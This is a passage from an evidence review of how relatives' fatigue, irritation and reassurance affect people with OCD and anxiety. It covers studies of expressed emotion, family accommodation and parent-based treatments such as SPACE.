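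In a 2008 meta-analysis of research on Coyne's theory, Starr and Davila found that reassurance seeking had a moderate correlation with depression (0.32) and a weak one with rejection by other people (0.14). The weaker correlation means that differences in reassurance seeking account for about 2% of the differences in rejection. Repeated asking does seem to strain relationships, but whether people reject someone depends mostly on other things.

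Partners don't all react to reassurance seeking in the same way. Evraire, Dozois and Wilde had 110 heterosexual couples keep daily diaries for *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust* (2022). Women who worried about being abandoned trusted their partners less the day after seeking reassurance, as did men who were uncomfortable with closeness. But those men's partners reported more trust the next day, perhaps because they were pleased that a usually distant man had shown he needed them.

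Irritation can also make the answers worse. According to *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders*, the strain that repeated requests put on a relationship lowers the quality of later replies. A weary "yes, it's off" gives a doubtful person more reason for suspicion than the first friendly answer did. The strain may also do longer-term harm. *Excessive reassurance-seeking and anxiety among Chinese new urban older adults* (2025), which applies Coyne's theory to anxiety, notes that strained relationships can leave people with less support when they are under stress.

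### Hostile and non-hostile criticism

One study bears fairly directly on whether relatives' irritation helps or harms people with OCD. In *Expressed Emotion and Behavior Therapy Outcome*, Chambless and Steketee (1999) followed 60 outpatients with OCD and 41 with panic disorder and agoraphobia through 22 sessions of exposure-based treatment. Before treatment, interviewers talked for an hour or two with the relatives each patient lived with, without the patient present. Trained raters scored recordings of the interviews for expressed emotion, which includes criticism, hostility and emotional overinvolvement.

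Raters counted a critical comment whenever a relative showed dislike of something about the patient. One relative, describing what happened when the patient got stuck on an obsession, said, "yeah, I nag. It bugs the hell out of me." Raters scored hostility when the criticism became general or the relative rejected the patient as a person. One wife said she had told her husband, "If that's the way you're going to be, that's it. We're through." About a third of the main relatives were hostile.

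Eighteen patients dropped out early, none of them much improved. After Chambless and Steketee adjusted for the other kinds of expressed emotion, the odds of dropping out were about six times as high for patients with a hostile relative. That estimate is very imprecise, since the standard error they report implies a 95% confidence interval from just above 1 to about 33.

They measured improvement in three ways among the patients who stayed in treatment, and the results differed.

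| Outcome measure | Hostility | Criticism without hostility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients' ratings of their main feared situations | Less improvement, but only when the analysis left out how critical patients thought the relative was | No significant link |
| A practical test of three tasks that patients found very hard | No significant link | More improvement |
| Functioning at work, with money and in social life | Less improvement, but only when the relative wasn't a spouse | No significant link |

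Chambless and Steketee suggest that a relative who is openly dissatisfied with the symptoms but doesn't reject the patient may help keep the patient working at an unpleasant treatment. They call this "quite tentative", since it rests on one measure out of three, which only 68 patients completed. An earlier study of 20 people with agoraphobia also found that those with more critical spouses tended to do better a year or two after treatment. But in a study of 31 people with post-traumatic stress disorder, criticism and hostility both predicted less improvement. The two were more closely linked in that sample, so fewer relatives were critical without also being hostile.

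Patients who thought their relative was very critical improved less on the ratings of feared situations. These impressions correlated only weakly (0.15) with the number of critical comments in the interviews. A relative who made many critical remarks to an interviewer might not seem critical at home, and some patients may have heard criticism in fairly neutral remarks.

None of this shows that expressed emotion caused the results. Some unmeasured characteristic of a patient could make relatives hostile and also make treatment harder. The effects also may not last. Steketee and Chambless (2001), in *Does expressed emotion predict behaviour therapy outcome at follow‐up*, followed up 54 improved patients a year later. Expressed emotion didn't predict which of them got worse, except that patients with agoraphobia whose relatives were critical functioned somewhat worse socially than before. Only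 11% had relapsed, so the study had little chance of detecting a link between expressed emotion and relapse.

The evidence for depression is mixed. *Effectiveness of family psychoeducation for major depressive disorder* cites a study of 39 people in which 59% of those whose spouses scored high on expressed emotion relapsed, while none of the others did. It also cites a study that found no clear link. Treatment may offer some protection. *Association Between Expressed Emotion and Relapse of Bipolar Disorder* (2026) describes a trial in which critical comments were linked to more depressive episodes among patients in supportive therapy but not among those in cognitive behavioural therapy.

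Chambless and Steketee didn't measure limits, so their results don't show that firm limits help and angry ones harm. A relative could complain bitterly to the interviewer and still check the stove every time the patient asked. Another could calmly refuse to check and give the raters nothing to score. The relative who nagged was also plainly irritated. The study separates annoyance at what a patient does from rejection of the patient. It gives moderate evidence that rejection is harmful and weak evidence that annoyance might help people who are already in treatment.

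### Who benefits

On these theories, fatigue and anger both benefit the listener. Fatigue turns his attention back to the tax return, and anger pressures the woman to consider his convenience. Neither depends on whether she is ready to manage without an answer.

A person whose irritated partner stops answering her could still benefit from the silence, either by learning to do without the answer or, as Saini and Bailen suggest, by seeking treatment. A calm partner could also stop answering and suggest treatment himself, with less risk that she feels rejected. Irritation may have an advantage over politeness because it is hard to miss. Most of Mastroianni's participants were too polite to show that they wanted the conversation to end, and a patient listener may never mention that anything is wrong.

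Irritation is most likely to do harm when it turns into contempt for the person, or when the person's question was about the relationship. It can also make the person ask less without making them less afraid. Farrell, Waters and colleagues (2023) note in *Closing the Gap for Children with OCD* that refusals can cause severe disruption at home in families with a child who has the disorder. An adult who dreads her partner's temper may make no scene, but phone her sister and ask her instead.

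## How relatives respond to repeated questions

Most relatives of people with OCD report that they keep answering repeated questions. Researchers have mainly studied this by asking relatives what happens at home. The partner in the stove example stopped answering on the fifth call. If most relatives did the same, a person with OCD who turned to a chatbot would lose a real limit on how often they could get an answer.

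### How many relatives join in

In 1995, Calvocoressi and colleagues studied 34 adults with OCD, each cared for by a spouse or parent. Thirty of the 34 relatives accommodated the disorder to some degree, and about a third often gave reassurance, joined in compulsions and took over the patient's usual tasks. A few gave way because the patient threatened violence. In a 1999 study by the same group, 88% of spouses and parents accommodated the disorder.

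Later figures are as high or higher. *Characteristics and predictors of family accommodation in Turkish individuals with obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2023) cites evidence that nearly 90% of family members accommodate. The British Psychological Society describes a study of 20 couples in which every partner did at least some checking for the patient. Pontillo, Demaria and colleagues gave a questionnaire to the parents of 51 children and adolescents with OCD in Rome for *Clinical significance of family accommodation and parental psychological distress* (2020). Every parent reported some accommodation, most often reassurance or help avoiding things. They also cite a study of 150 young patients in which all the families accommodated and 80% gave reassurance.

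These percentages are based on a low threshold for accommodation. Pontillo and colleagues counted any parent who scored above zero on at least one of nine questions, and 36 of the 51 families reached their cut-off for moderate accommodation. A partner who answers four calls and shouts at the fifth would count as accommodating in all of these studies. So the figures show that few relatives refuse from the start, but not how many give up partway through an evening.

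Most of these families had also come to a clinic. In some households, relatives may have stopped answering early on, and the questions may then have gradually stopped. Researchers who recruit from clinics would rarely meet such households.

### Why the link with severity doesn't settle the matter

Relatives of people with more severe OCD tend to accommodate more. *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Palardy, El-Baalbaki et al., 2018) reviewed 17 studies of adults and found this pattern in all but one, which concerned hoarding. It also reports two meta-analyses that included children. The correlation between accommodation and severity was 0.35 in the first, which combined 14 studies, and 0.42 in the second, which combined 41. Accommodation is therefore associated with about 12% of the variation in severity in the first analysis and 18% in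 the second.

The correlation alone can't establish that answering makes patients worse, or that they would improve if their relatives stopped. The partner's answers may be strengthening the woman's doubts, or he may be answering more because her doubts have got worse and she phones more often. A patient with few rituals also gives relatives little to join in with. Something else could also cause both, such as an anxious temperament that a parent and child share.

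Statistical modelling doesn't show whether accommodation affects symptoms or symptoms affect accommodation if researchers measure both at one point in time. Palardy and colleagues describe one team that used accommodation to predict severity and another that used symptoms to predict accommodation. Both predictions worked because the two are correlated.

Repeated measurements are more informative than single ones. In *Bidirectional Relationship Between Family Accommodation and Youth Anxiety During Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment* (2022), Bertelsen, Himle and Håland followed 73 Norwegians aged 12 to 18 through ten sessions of group therapy for anxiety disorders. At each session, the parents rated their own accommodation and the young people rated their own anxiety. The researchers tested whether each rating predicted the other at the next session.

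More accommodation by parents at one session predicted slightly more anxiety in the child at the next, with a standardised effect of 0.11 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.17). The effect of anxiety on later accommodation was about twice as large, at 0.23 (0.08 to 0.38). Bertelsen and colleagues had expected accommodation to have the larger effect. Based on these results, parents mostly react to a child's anxiety, but their reaction also contributes a little to it.

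The study excluded young people with OCD and took place during a treatment that targeted both anxiety and accommodation. Both ratings fell over the ten sessions, and a shared decline can make one rating seem to predict the other. Still, the study is better evidence about the direction of the effect than any correlation from a single survey, and it suggests that a parent who stops accommodating can expect a modest effect.

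### What 42 carers do when asked

Kobori, Salkovskis and colleagues (2017) give the most detailed figures on reassurance in *Carer's perception of and reaction to reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*. They sent matching questionnaires to 42 people with OCD in the UK and to the person each asked most often for reassurance. Most of these carers were spouses, partners or parents, and four were friends.

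All 42 carers gave reassurance directly at least sometimes, and 28 did so often or all the time. Seventeen said they gave it every hour, two said "all the time", and ten said every day. The largest group, 23 carers, said they gave the same reassurance two or three times before the patient stopped asking, and eleven said four times or more. Twenty-seven said the patient at least sometimes wanted particular words, such as "you are clean".

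Twenty-seven of the 42 carers said that giving reassurance put at least a moderate strain on them, and 14 of those chose "very much" or "extremely". Kobori and colleagues don't report whether the most strained carers cut the questions off sooner, which would have directly tested whether fatigue sets a limit. But every carer was still answering, so strain had not made any of them stop for good.

The questionnaire also asked carers why they gave reassurance. They rated eleven reasons from 0 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree).

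| Reason for giving reassurance | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| It shows that I'm supporting the person | 4.71 |
| It shows how much I care | 4.57 |
| Their anxiety would otherwise become unbearable to them | 4.48 |
| I don't know what else to do | 4.21 |
| I have no alternatives | 4.00 |
| It's a habit | 3.45 |
| They won't leave me alone otherwise | 3.29 |
| I get too tired to do anything else | 3.02 |
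| Something awful might happen otherwise | 2.90 |
| They would get angry | 2.88 |
| It can improve their obsessional problems | 2.81 |

Tiredness appears here as a reason for answering. The average rating of 3.02 is almost exactly the midpoint, but ratings varied widely, so some carers said this reason applied to them and others didn't. Answering because of tiredness makes sense if fatigue reflects what else a person could be doing, as Kurzban and colleagues propose. For the partner with the tax return, saying "yes, it's off" takes a few seconds, while refusing may start a twenty-minute argument. The more tired he is, the more attractive the short answer becomes. The claim that human limits protect people depends on tired listeners refusing, when they may equally well give in.

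Carers also predicted how the patient would feel after an answer and after a refusal, and patients rated how they themselves would feel. Both groups used a scale from −5 (much less than before) to +5 (much more).

| Situation | Reassured: carers | Reassured: patients | Anxious: carers | Anxious: patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The carer doesn't answer | −2.58 | −3.66 | +2.98 | +3.61 |
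| Soon after an answer | +1.65 | +3.02 | −1.20 | −1.46 |
| 20 minutes or more after an answer | +0.98 | +1.39 | +0.10 | +0.61 |

The carers understood the situation well. Patients and carers both said that an answer lowers anxiety only briefly and that a refusal raises it a lot. But the carers underestimated how reassured patients feel just after an answer and how unreassured they feel without one. Kobori and colleagues conclude that simply telling carers to stop answering wouldn't help.

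The comparison may be biased against refusing, though, because participants rated an answer at two points but a refusal only at the first. Rachman's patients calmed down within about an hour when they held back from checking. If people whose relatives refuse to answer calm down at a similar rate, a rating taken an hour later might show little difference between answering and refusing. Participants also didn't record their feelings as they happened, and the couples filled in the forms at home, where they could have discussed their responses.

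### Knowing better and answering anyway

For *I Do Not Know What Else To Do* (2015), Halldorsson, Salkovskis and colleagues interviewed ten carers of people with OCD for about half an hour each. Seven were partners, two were mothers and one was a daughter. They had been carers for between 8 and 30 years.

Eight of the ten relatives thought that reassurance made the disorder worse in the long run, but all ten usually gave it. Six said they tried something else first, such as reminding the person that reassurance feeds OCD, but they tended to end up giving reassurance anyway. One mother would tell her daughter to let the thought pass, and to be like a reed that bends in a storm. The daughter would say that it wasn't her fault, and the mother would reply that of course it wasn't. The mother noticed during the interview that this was reassurance too.

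Many of these carers were angry or frustrated. Frustration came up so often that Halldorsson and colleagues treated it as a theme running through most of the others, but it didn't make the carers stop answering. Five of the ten said they felt guilty, in some cases because they had lost their temper. One daughter said she got quite angry at her mother's "ridiculous question" and felt terrible afterwards. Carers who feel guilty about getting irritated seem more likely to answer again than to refuse for good, although the interviews didn't establish what they did next.

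Showing weariness could also lead to more questions. Some carers said that if they looked casual or uninterested, the person kept asking until they answered properly. One carer had to look the person straight in the eye and smile happily, and on bad days do so without blinking.

Carers who had tried withholding reassurance described consequences that made it hard to continue. A mother said that without it her daughter wouldn't eat, drink, wash or get out of bed. Another carer's boyfriend sometimes drank to suppress his frustration or anxiety. The daughter who got angry had read books about OCD. Sometimes she refused to discuss the worry, and at other times she repeated one fixed sentence whenever her mother asked. Both approaches made her mother more anxious, and the daughter didn't know what else to try. When the interviewer asked another carer for ideas about coping without reassurance,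 she said she was "too frightened of even trying to."

In one woman's account, her patience grew over time rather than wearing out. When her husband first developed OCD, 17 years earlier, she told him to pull himself together. As she came to understand that he couldn't help it, she gradually gave up that limit and simply reassured him.

Halldorsson and colleagues recruited carers whom the patient frequently asked for reassurance, and Kobori and colleagues recruited the person whom the patient asked most. Neither sample would include a relative who stopped answering years ago, so the two studies can't be used to estimate what share of all listeners eventually stop. They do show that many people with OCD have at least one person who still answers, which may be enough for someone seeking reassurance.

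### After a refusal

Some relatives refuse to answer, at least on some days. This protects the person asking only if they then ask less often, instead of taking their questions elsewhere.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis also asked the 20 patients they interviewed what happened when reassurance wasn't available or someone withheld it. All 20 said they typically became more fearful. Most of those with health anxiety also reported feeling more anxious. The group with OCD described a wider range of feelings, including frustration, anger and abandonment.

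Most participants then either kept asking the same person until they got what they wanted or looked for someone else. The search can extend far beyond the family. Halldorsson and colleagues mention people who repeatedly contact the police about unsolved hit-and-run accidents, fearing they have run someone over and forgotten it. The charity OCD Action compares refusing reassurance to turning off the water on someone who washes compulsively, and warns that the person will find another way to get relief.

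These accounts are people's summaries of what they usually do, and the interviews would have excluded anyone who had stopped asking after relatives refused. They also cover the hours after a refusal better than the months after it.

Behaviour therapists have long reasoned that if a person keeps asking because answers bring relief, the questions should eventually die out once the answers end, a process psychologists call extinction. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017) explain this reasoning in *Treatment of Obsessive Compulsive Disorder and excessive reassurance seeking*, a case study of a 78-year-old man they call Nick, but argue against applying it bluntly. They point out that therapists wouldn't lock the bathroom door on a patient who washes compulsively, and that withholding answers doesn't change the belief that makes the person ask. Therapists may also be able to handle an angry or desperate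 reaction that a spouse can't. A listener's exasperation may do little to stop the questions. Nick described his wife as "fed up" with his questions, and they argued about them, but he kept asking.

A few old cases suggest that extinction can work if the people around the patient apply it thoroughly. A community post on the website of NOCD, a company that treats OCD, recounts two. In the earlier one, staff on a treatment unit answered a patient's ritual questions with "I can't answer that" or "that question is a ritual", and she kept asking. They then stopped responding to the questions and instead turned away for a moment and changed the subject. The therapist, Hallam, said that this dramatically reduced the asking, but he collected no data. If he was right, even a refusal can keep a patient asking, which would fit Rachman's view that people who seek reassurance want a response more than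 information.

The other case, which Greta Francis published in 1988, comes closer to an experiment. An 11-year-old boy asked his parents many times a day whether he would throw up, die or go blind. When they stopped answering, he asked more at first and then less. The questions returned when his parents started answering again, and ended after they stopped a second time. Because the questions followed the parents' behaviour each time, the change is hard to attribute to coincidence. But this was one child, whose parents were following a therapist's plan, so the case is little evidence of what happens when a partner stops answering out of impatience.

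How a listener declines may also matter. Neal and Radomsky's experiment, summarised in a post on Altmetric, compared two kinds of feedback from a partner during a reassurance-seeking task. Fifty-one people got the kind of reply therapists typically teach relatives to use when they cut back on accommodation, and 51 got a reply focused on support. Participants found the supportive replies much more helpful and asked for reassurance slightly less after getting them, by a third of a standard deviation. The experiment compared ways of declining, so it doesn't show whether declining works better than answering.

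### Three answers, three refusals and another answer

The parents of Francis's young patient almost entirely stopped responding right away, but tired relatives are rarely so consistent. Halldorsson and colleagues note that carers who suspect they are making things worse often start to alternate between helping with rituals and opposing them.

Suppose the woman with the stove phones her partner seven times in one morning. He answers the first three calls kindly. By the fourth he is busy and annoyed, and he refuses to reassure her on that call or the next two. On the seventh she is in tears and he is too tired to argue, so he goes to the kitchen, looks at the knobs and tells her the stove is off.

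When a relative refuses three calls and gives in on the fourth, the caller experiences three refusals followed by a "yes", though he might feel that he held out. The "yes" also comes when she is most upset, so it rewards her most desperate call. If he holds out for five calls the next day and gives in on the sixth, she learns that five refusals aren't final either.

Psychologists call rewarding an act only some of the time intermittent reinforcement. In laboratory experiments, behaviour that was rewarded intermittently usually persists longer after the rewards end than behaviour that was rewarded every time. One common explanation is that it takes longer to notice that the rewards have ended when they were unreliable. Another is that the animal or person has learned to carry on through failures, because failures used to come just before a success.

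Some arithmetic shows how large the first effect could be. The partner refused three calls out of seven. If every call had that same chance of a refusal, the probability of five refusals in a row would be (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4%. A partner who refused only one call in 70 would have about the same probability of refusing any single call. So the woman would need to hear "no" five times in a row from the first partner to have as much reason to think something had changed as she would after one "no" from the second. In practice, a tired person's refusals tend to come in runs, which makes a long run even less surprising.

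The argument is that answering some calls and refusing others makes the habit harder to break later. It doesn't mean that the partner should answer every call, since that rewards constant asking and may well lead the caller to phone more often.

Fatigue is particularly likely to produce such a mixture because it rises and falls over the listener's day, and the person asking can learn the pattern. Halldorsson and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which people with OCD carefully chose the right person and moment to avoid a confrontation. If the woman finds that her partner snaps before lunch and is gentle in the evening, she learns from his irritation to ask in the evening.

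Giving in also rewards the partner. He learns that answering is the quickest way to end her distress and stop the phone ringing, so he is more likely to give in next time. *Biological, Psychosocial, and Microbial Determinants of Childhood-Onset Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, a 2025 review, describes accommodation by relatives as negatively reinforced in this way. Because he gives in, she also learns to persist.

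A boundary can avoid the problem if it is predictable. A relative who says "I'll tell you once each morning, and after that I won't discuss the stove" still gives an answer, but the caller knows when she will get it and has nothing to gain by calling a fifth time. Setting the rule deliberately isn't enough if the relative can't keep to it, as happened with the daughter who repeated a fixed sentence to her mother. When a relative gives in on the seventh call, the caller learns that calling again can work, just as she does when a relative's bad mood passes.

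It is uncertain how far any of this applies to reassurance. None of the studies of carers tracked individual questions and answers, so the argument rests on learning experiments with much simpler behaviour. Unlike a rat pressing a lever, the woman is afraid that the house will burn down, and that fear might keep her phoning however often her partner has answered before. Half of the health-anxious people in Halldorsson and Salkovskis's interviews didn't feel better after an answer, which makes it less clear what the reward would be. Researchers could test the idea with diaries from families who agree to stop answering. If it is right, the questions should take longest to fade where the relatives had wavered most beforehand.

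## Treatments that teach relatives to stop reassuring

Trials in which therapists teach relatives to stop answering ritual questions are the closest thing to causal evidence that a listener's limits help the person asking. The Yale psychologist Eli Lebowitz and his colleagues developed Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), the treatment that focuses most on accommodation. The therapist sees only the anxious child's parents.

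### How parents cut back

Suppose a nine-year-old girl is afraid of burglars and asks her mother every night whether the doors are locked. Her mother says yes, sometimes a dozen times, and often goes downstairs to look. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the protocol for a study using a Dutch translation of SPACE, describes 12 weekly sessions of an hour each. For this family they might go as follows:

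1. The therapist explains the programme and teaches the mother a supportive response. It acknowledges the girl's fear and expresses confidence that she can cope with it, for example, "I can see you're frightened, and I know you can get through this."
2. The therapist and the mother list everything she does because of the fear. She answers the question, checks the doors, leaves the landing light on and sits by the bed until her daughter falls asleep.
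3. They pick one item to change first and write a detailed plan. The mother will say once, at bedtime, that the doors are locked. If her daughter asks again, she will give the supportive response instead.
4. The mother announces the plan to her daughter in a letter.
5. She keeps to the plan, including on nights when her daughter cries.
6. When that change has held, they choose the next item on the list.

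The programme also has modules on dealing with the child's reactions. The girl may well ask more often at first, as the boy in Greta Francis's 1988 case did when his parents stopped answering. A mother who expects this is less likely to decide that the plan has failed.

The plan covers only what the mother does, so she can carry it out even if her daughter objects. The supportive response gives her something to say when her daughter asks, and it is about the girl rather than the doors. The response could still become a ritual if the girl came to need it ten times a night.

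### SPACE compared with therapy for the child

In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to SPACE (64) or to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for the child (60). Both treatments had 12 weekly sessions. The children in CBT practised facing their fears with a therapist. Their mothers had three meetings of about 20 minutes with that therapist, who had instructions not to give parenting advice. These details come from Zilcha-Mano, Shimshoni and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Child Agreement on Family Accommodation*, a later analysis of the same trial.

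About 60% of the children in each group no longer had any anxiety disorder after treatment, according to Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior*. The evaluators who judged this didn't know which treatment a child had received. Symptoms improved significantly in 87.5% of the SPACE group and 75.5% of the CBT group.

The trial was designed to test whether SPACE was non-inferior to CBT, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so finding no significant difference wouldn't have been enough. Researchers first set the margin at the largest shortfall they would accept, such as a third of a standard deviation on an anxiety scale. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments, and the new treatment passes only if the worst value in that interval is within the margin.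 Lebowitz and colleagues based their margins on statistical and clinical considerations, and SPACE passed on the diagnostic interviews and on ratings by clinicians, parents and children.

The improvement rates match 42 of 48 children and 37 of 49. These total 97, the number of families who completed the trial, so the rates probably leave out the 27 who didn't. On these numbers, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from SPACE doing 3 percentage points worse than CBT to 27 points better. Although the 60% rates are equal, with groups of this size the true rates could differ by nearly 20 points in either direction.

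The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how many of these children would have improved anyway over three months. The case that SPACE works therefore depends on other evidence that CBT works. Relying on that evidence is reasonable because CBT is an established treatment for childhood anxiety.

The trial also didn't count the children's questions. Its accommodation questionnaire adds up nine items on how often parents join in with symptoms or rearrange family routines, and reassurance is only one way of doing that. A mother could lower her score by no longer speaking for a shy child in shops. The trial supports the idea that children benefit when parents stop accommodating, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from parents leaving questions unanswered, or whether the children asked somebody else. Only about a quarter of the families that Zilcha-Mano and colleagues analysed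 had a father who attended at least one SPACE session, so many children may have had a second parent who heard about the plan only second-hand.

In a second trial, *Randomized trial comparing standard versus light intensity parent training for anxious youth*, Storch, Guzick and colleagues (2024) gave SPACE to the parents of 68 young people aged 7 to 17 with anxiety, OCD or both. One group of parents got the standard 12 sessions by video, and the other got a book plus four sessions. The response rate was 70% for the standard version and 68% for the lighter one. Young people in the lighter group reported more anxiety straight after treatment, but the difference was no longer significant a month later. Parents may need only a clear plan and a little help with it. But this trial had no untreated group either, so both groups may have improved mostly with time. Lebowitz and another member of the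 team earn royalties and training income from SPACE, which is another reason to want trials by other research teams.

### Families of people with OCD

For young people with OCD, therapists usually treat the child and the family together. *Change Patterns During Family-Based Treatment for Pediatric Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (McGrath, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial by Peris and Piacentini that compared two versions of CBT. In the standard version, parents were involved and learned about the disorder. The fuller version added sessions on accommodation, blame, conflict and how the family solves problems. With the fuller version, 68% of the young people responded and 58% reached remission, compared with 40% and 27% with the standard one. Since both groups had CBT, the extra family work probably accounts for the difference, but it changed several things at once.

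In an earlier meta-analysis of family treatment for young people with OCD, McGrath and Abbott found that treatments addressing more aspects of family life reduced accommodation more, but didn't reduce OCD symptoms more. Similarly, in the SPACE trial, parents in the SPACE group cut accommodation significantly more than parents in the CBT group, but the children's anxiety fell about equally. CBT may have helped through the children's own practice instead. Still, if each further cut in accommodation improved symptoms further, we would expect different results from both studies.

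The adult trials are smaller. Kobayashi, Kanie and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of Family-Based Treatment for OCD in Japan*, randomly assigned 18 adults with OCD, each with one relative (usually a parent), to usual care alone or with 16 weekly sessions of exposure and response prevention (ERP). The relatives joined the patient for 20 minutes in eight of the sessions, where they identified how they accommodated the OCD, practised other ways of responding, and drew up a family contract for the patient's goals.

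On the standard 40-point scale of OCD severity, the average score fell from 26.7 to 16.6 in the ERP group and from 27.8 to 26.4 in the usual-care group. Five of the nine patients in the ERP group responded to treatment, and none in the usual-care group did. But one group had a full course of ERP and the other had none, so it's unknown how much the relatives contributed to the improvement. Accommodation didn't fall significantly more in the ERP group, though that comparison is hard to interpret because the groups started far apart, with relatives' average scores of 22 and 37.

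Two trials that Kobayashi and colleagues cite come closer to testing the relatives' part. In one, adding two sessions for relatives on reducing accommodation was followed by a significant drop in patients' OCD symptoms. In the other, patients on medication also received either a brief family treatment or relaxation exercises. OCD severity, accommodation and expressed emotion (a measure that includes relatives' criticism and hostility) all fell more with the family treatment. Because relatives became both less accommodating and less harsh, either change could have helped.

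### Whether accommodation falls before symptoms

If treatment works by reducing accommodation, accommodation should fall before symptoms do. But symptoms could also fall first, since parents have less to accommodate when their child is less frightened.

Measurements taken only before and after treatment can't separate the two. Storch and colleagues found that the change in accommodation was associated with anxiety at the end of treatment, but both had been changing over the same 12 weeks. Cabrera, Buitron and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the same limit in the title of their paper on irritable children, *Parent Accommodation Contemporaneously Mediates the Association Between Youth Irritability and Youth Anxiety Treatment Outcome*. "Contemporaneously" means that the mediation they found doesn't show which change came first.

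Studies with repeated measurements disagree about whether accommodation leads to symptoms or follows them. McGrath and colleagues cite a trial by Piacentini and others that compared family CBT with relaxation training for young people with OCD. In that trial, accommodation changed before the children's ratings of their symptoms did, but this finding was preliminary and was not the trial's main purpose. In the Norwegian study of anxious teenagers by Bertelsen and colleagues, anxiety predicted later accommodation about twice as strongly as accommodation predicted later anxiety. They concluded that treatment should target both at once. They also estimated from their model that, for about 3% of the teenagers, more accommodation was followed by less anxiety.

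McGrath and colleagues tracked 15 young people with OCD and their parents nearly every week through family treatment. Symptoms and accommodation both fell steadily, with most of the change in the first eight sessions. Neither predicted the other from one phase of treatment to the next. The researchers suggest the two may simply fall in parallel, or each may speed up the other's decline. With 15 families, the study could also have missed a fairly large effect.

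Zilcha-Mano and colleagues studied the largest sample, 104 of the families in the SPACE trial. Mothers and children rated accommodation and anxiety at the start, halfway through and at the end. The averages below combine both treatments, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Average score | Start | Halfway | End | Share of the fall in the first half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accommodation, rated by mothers | 15.2 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 32% |
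| Anxiety, rated by mothers | 31.1 | 28.0 | 19.7 | 27% |
| Accommodation, rated by children | 13.4 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 74% |
| Anxiety, rated by children | 32.1 | 27.1 | 20.8 | 44% |

In the children's reports, accommodation fell mostly in the first half of treatment and more than half of the drop in anxiety came later, as one would expect if reducing accommodation reduced anxiety. In the mothers' reports, both fell together, mostly in the second half. Averages also can't show whether the children whose mothers changed early were the ones who got better.

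The statistical analysis did look at individual families, and found no simple tendency for less accommodation to be followed by less anxiety. Children were less anxious at the next measurement if they and their mothers had agreed that accommodation was high, or agreed that it was low, than if they had agreed that it was moderate. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues suggest that agreeing on a high level may convince a family that something has to change, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The model also didn't adjust for each child's anxiety at the previous measurement, so its results are weak evidence about what caused later changes.

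Part of the problem is that family members disagree about how much accommodation takes place. At the start of the trial, mothers' and children's ratings of accommodation correlated at only 0.09. A child may not notice what a parent does while the child is at school, or may not regard an unhelpful act as help. The results also depend on who fills in the forms. In McGrath and colleagues' study, parents' ratings of accommodation correlated at 0.58 to 0.78 with their own ratings of the child's OCD, but at only 0.06 to 0.35 with the child's ratings. A parent who feels that things are going badly may give worse ratings on both forms.

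### Fewer answers, more warmth or better training

In SPACE, the mother stops saying that the doors are locked and starts saying that she understands the fear and trusts her daughter to cope. To find out which change matters, researchers could teach some parents to add the supportive response but keep answering, others only to stop answering, and a third group to do both. None of the trials above did this.

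*Boundaries on Parent Involvement in Their Child's Anxiety Cognitive-Behavioral-Treatment Outcome* describes a related trial with 254 young people. Families were randomly assigned to CBT for the child alone, CBT plus training in how parents reinforce a child's behaviour, or CBT plus training in the parent's relationship with the child. A review, *Moving Beyond Moderation to Identify Differential Treatment Effects of Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, reports that children gained more from the reinforcement training than they would have from CBT alone if their parents had scored high on negative reinforcement, which here means roughly that they rewarded anxious behaviour by taking away whatever upset the child. Children gained more from the relationship training than they would have from CBT alone if their parents were already more accepting.

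The first result fits the idea that answering less helps, since those parents had been answering the most. The second is harder to explain if warmth works by compensating for a cold home. Both results rest on parents' ratings of their children's anxiety, and the parents knew what training they had received.

In *Moderators of response to child-based and parent-based child anxiety treatment*, Lebowitz, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues (2021) searched the SPACE trial for children who did better with one treatment than the other. Before treatment, observers watched each mother and child work on difficult puzzles and scored how negative the mother was. According to the parents' ratings, children of less negative mothers improved more with CBT. Children of more negative mothers improved more with SPACE, but only if the children also had higher levels of the hormone oxytocin. SPACE may therefore help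 partly by replacing harsh replies with supportive ones. The finding is tentative because it came from a search through 39 variables in a fairly small trial. By the children's own ratings, those who happened to get the treatment that supposedly suited them better improved barely more than the others.

Parent training alone doesn't seem to be enough. *A Qualitative Study of Participant Feedback on an Acceptance and Commitment Therapy Group-Based Intervention for Parents of Youth with Anxiety Disorders* notes that adding it to CBT for anxious children hasn't improved short-term results. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues think parents' involvement may help only when therapists work directly on accommodation. That would fit the success of SPACE, but the Peris and Piacentini trial had good results with a much broader programme, so it isn't clear how narrowly treatment needs to focus on accommodation.

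Parents may also get better at tolerating their child's distress. McGrath and colleagues asked parents each week how difficult they found this. When parents tolerated the distress better before treatment, their children's own ratings of their OCD improved more in the first phase. After a child's symptoms eased, parents also found the distress easier to tolerate. A mother who can listen to her daughter cry without panicking is more able to keep to the plan and also shows her that the fear is bearable. The measure was a single question put to 15 families, so this is mainly an idea for larger studies to test.

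Neal and Radomsky's laboratory experiment, in which a warm refusal did better than a plain one, gives some support for changing the reply itself. Researchers would learn more about what happens when a mother replaces an answer with a supportive reply if they compared the two directly and counted the questions over the following days.

### A planned limit and a tired one

The partner in the stove example could adapt this method. On Sunday evening, when nobody is worried about the stove, he might tell the woman that from tomorrow he will check it once before he leaves and send her one message. If she phones about it after that, he will say that he can hear how frightened she is and that he believes she can get through the morning. He might add that they are doing this so she can go back to working full days.

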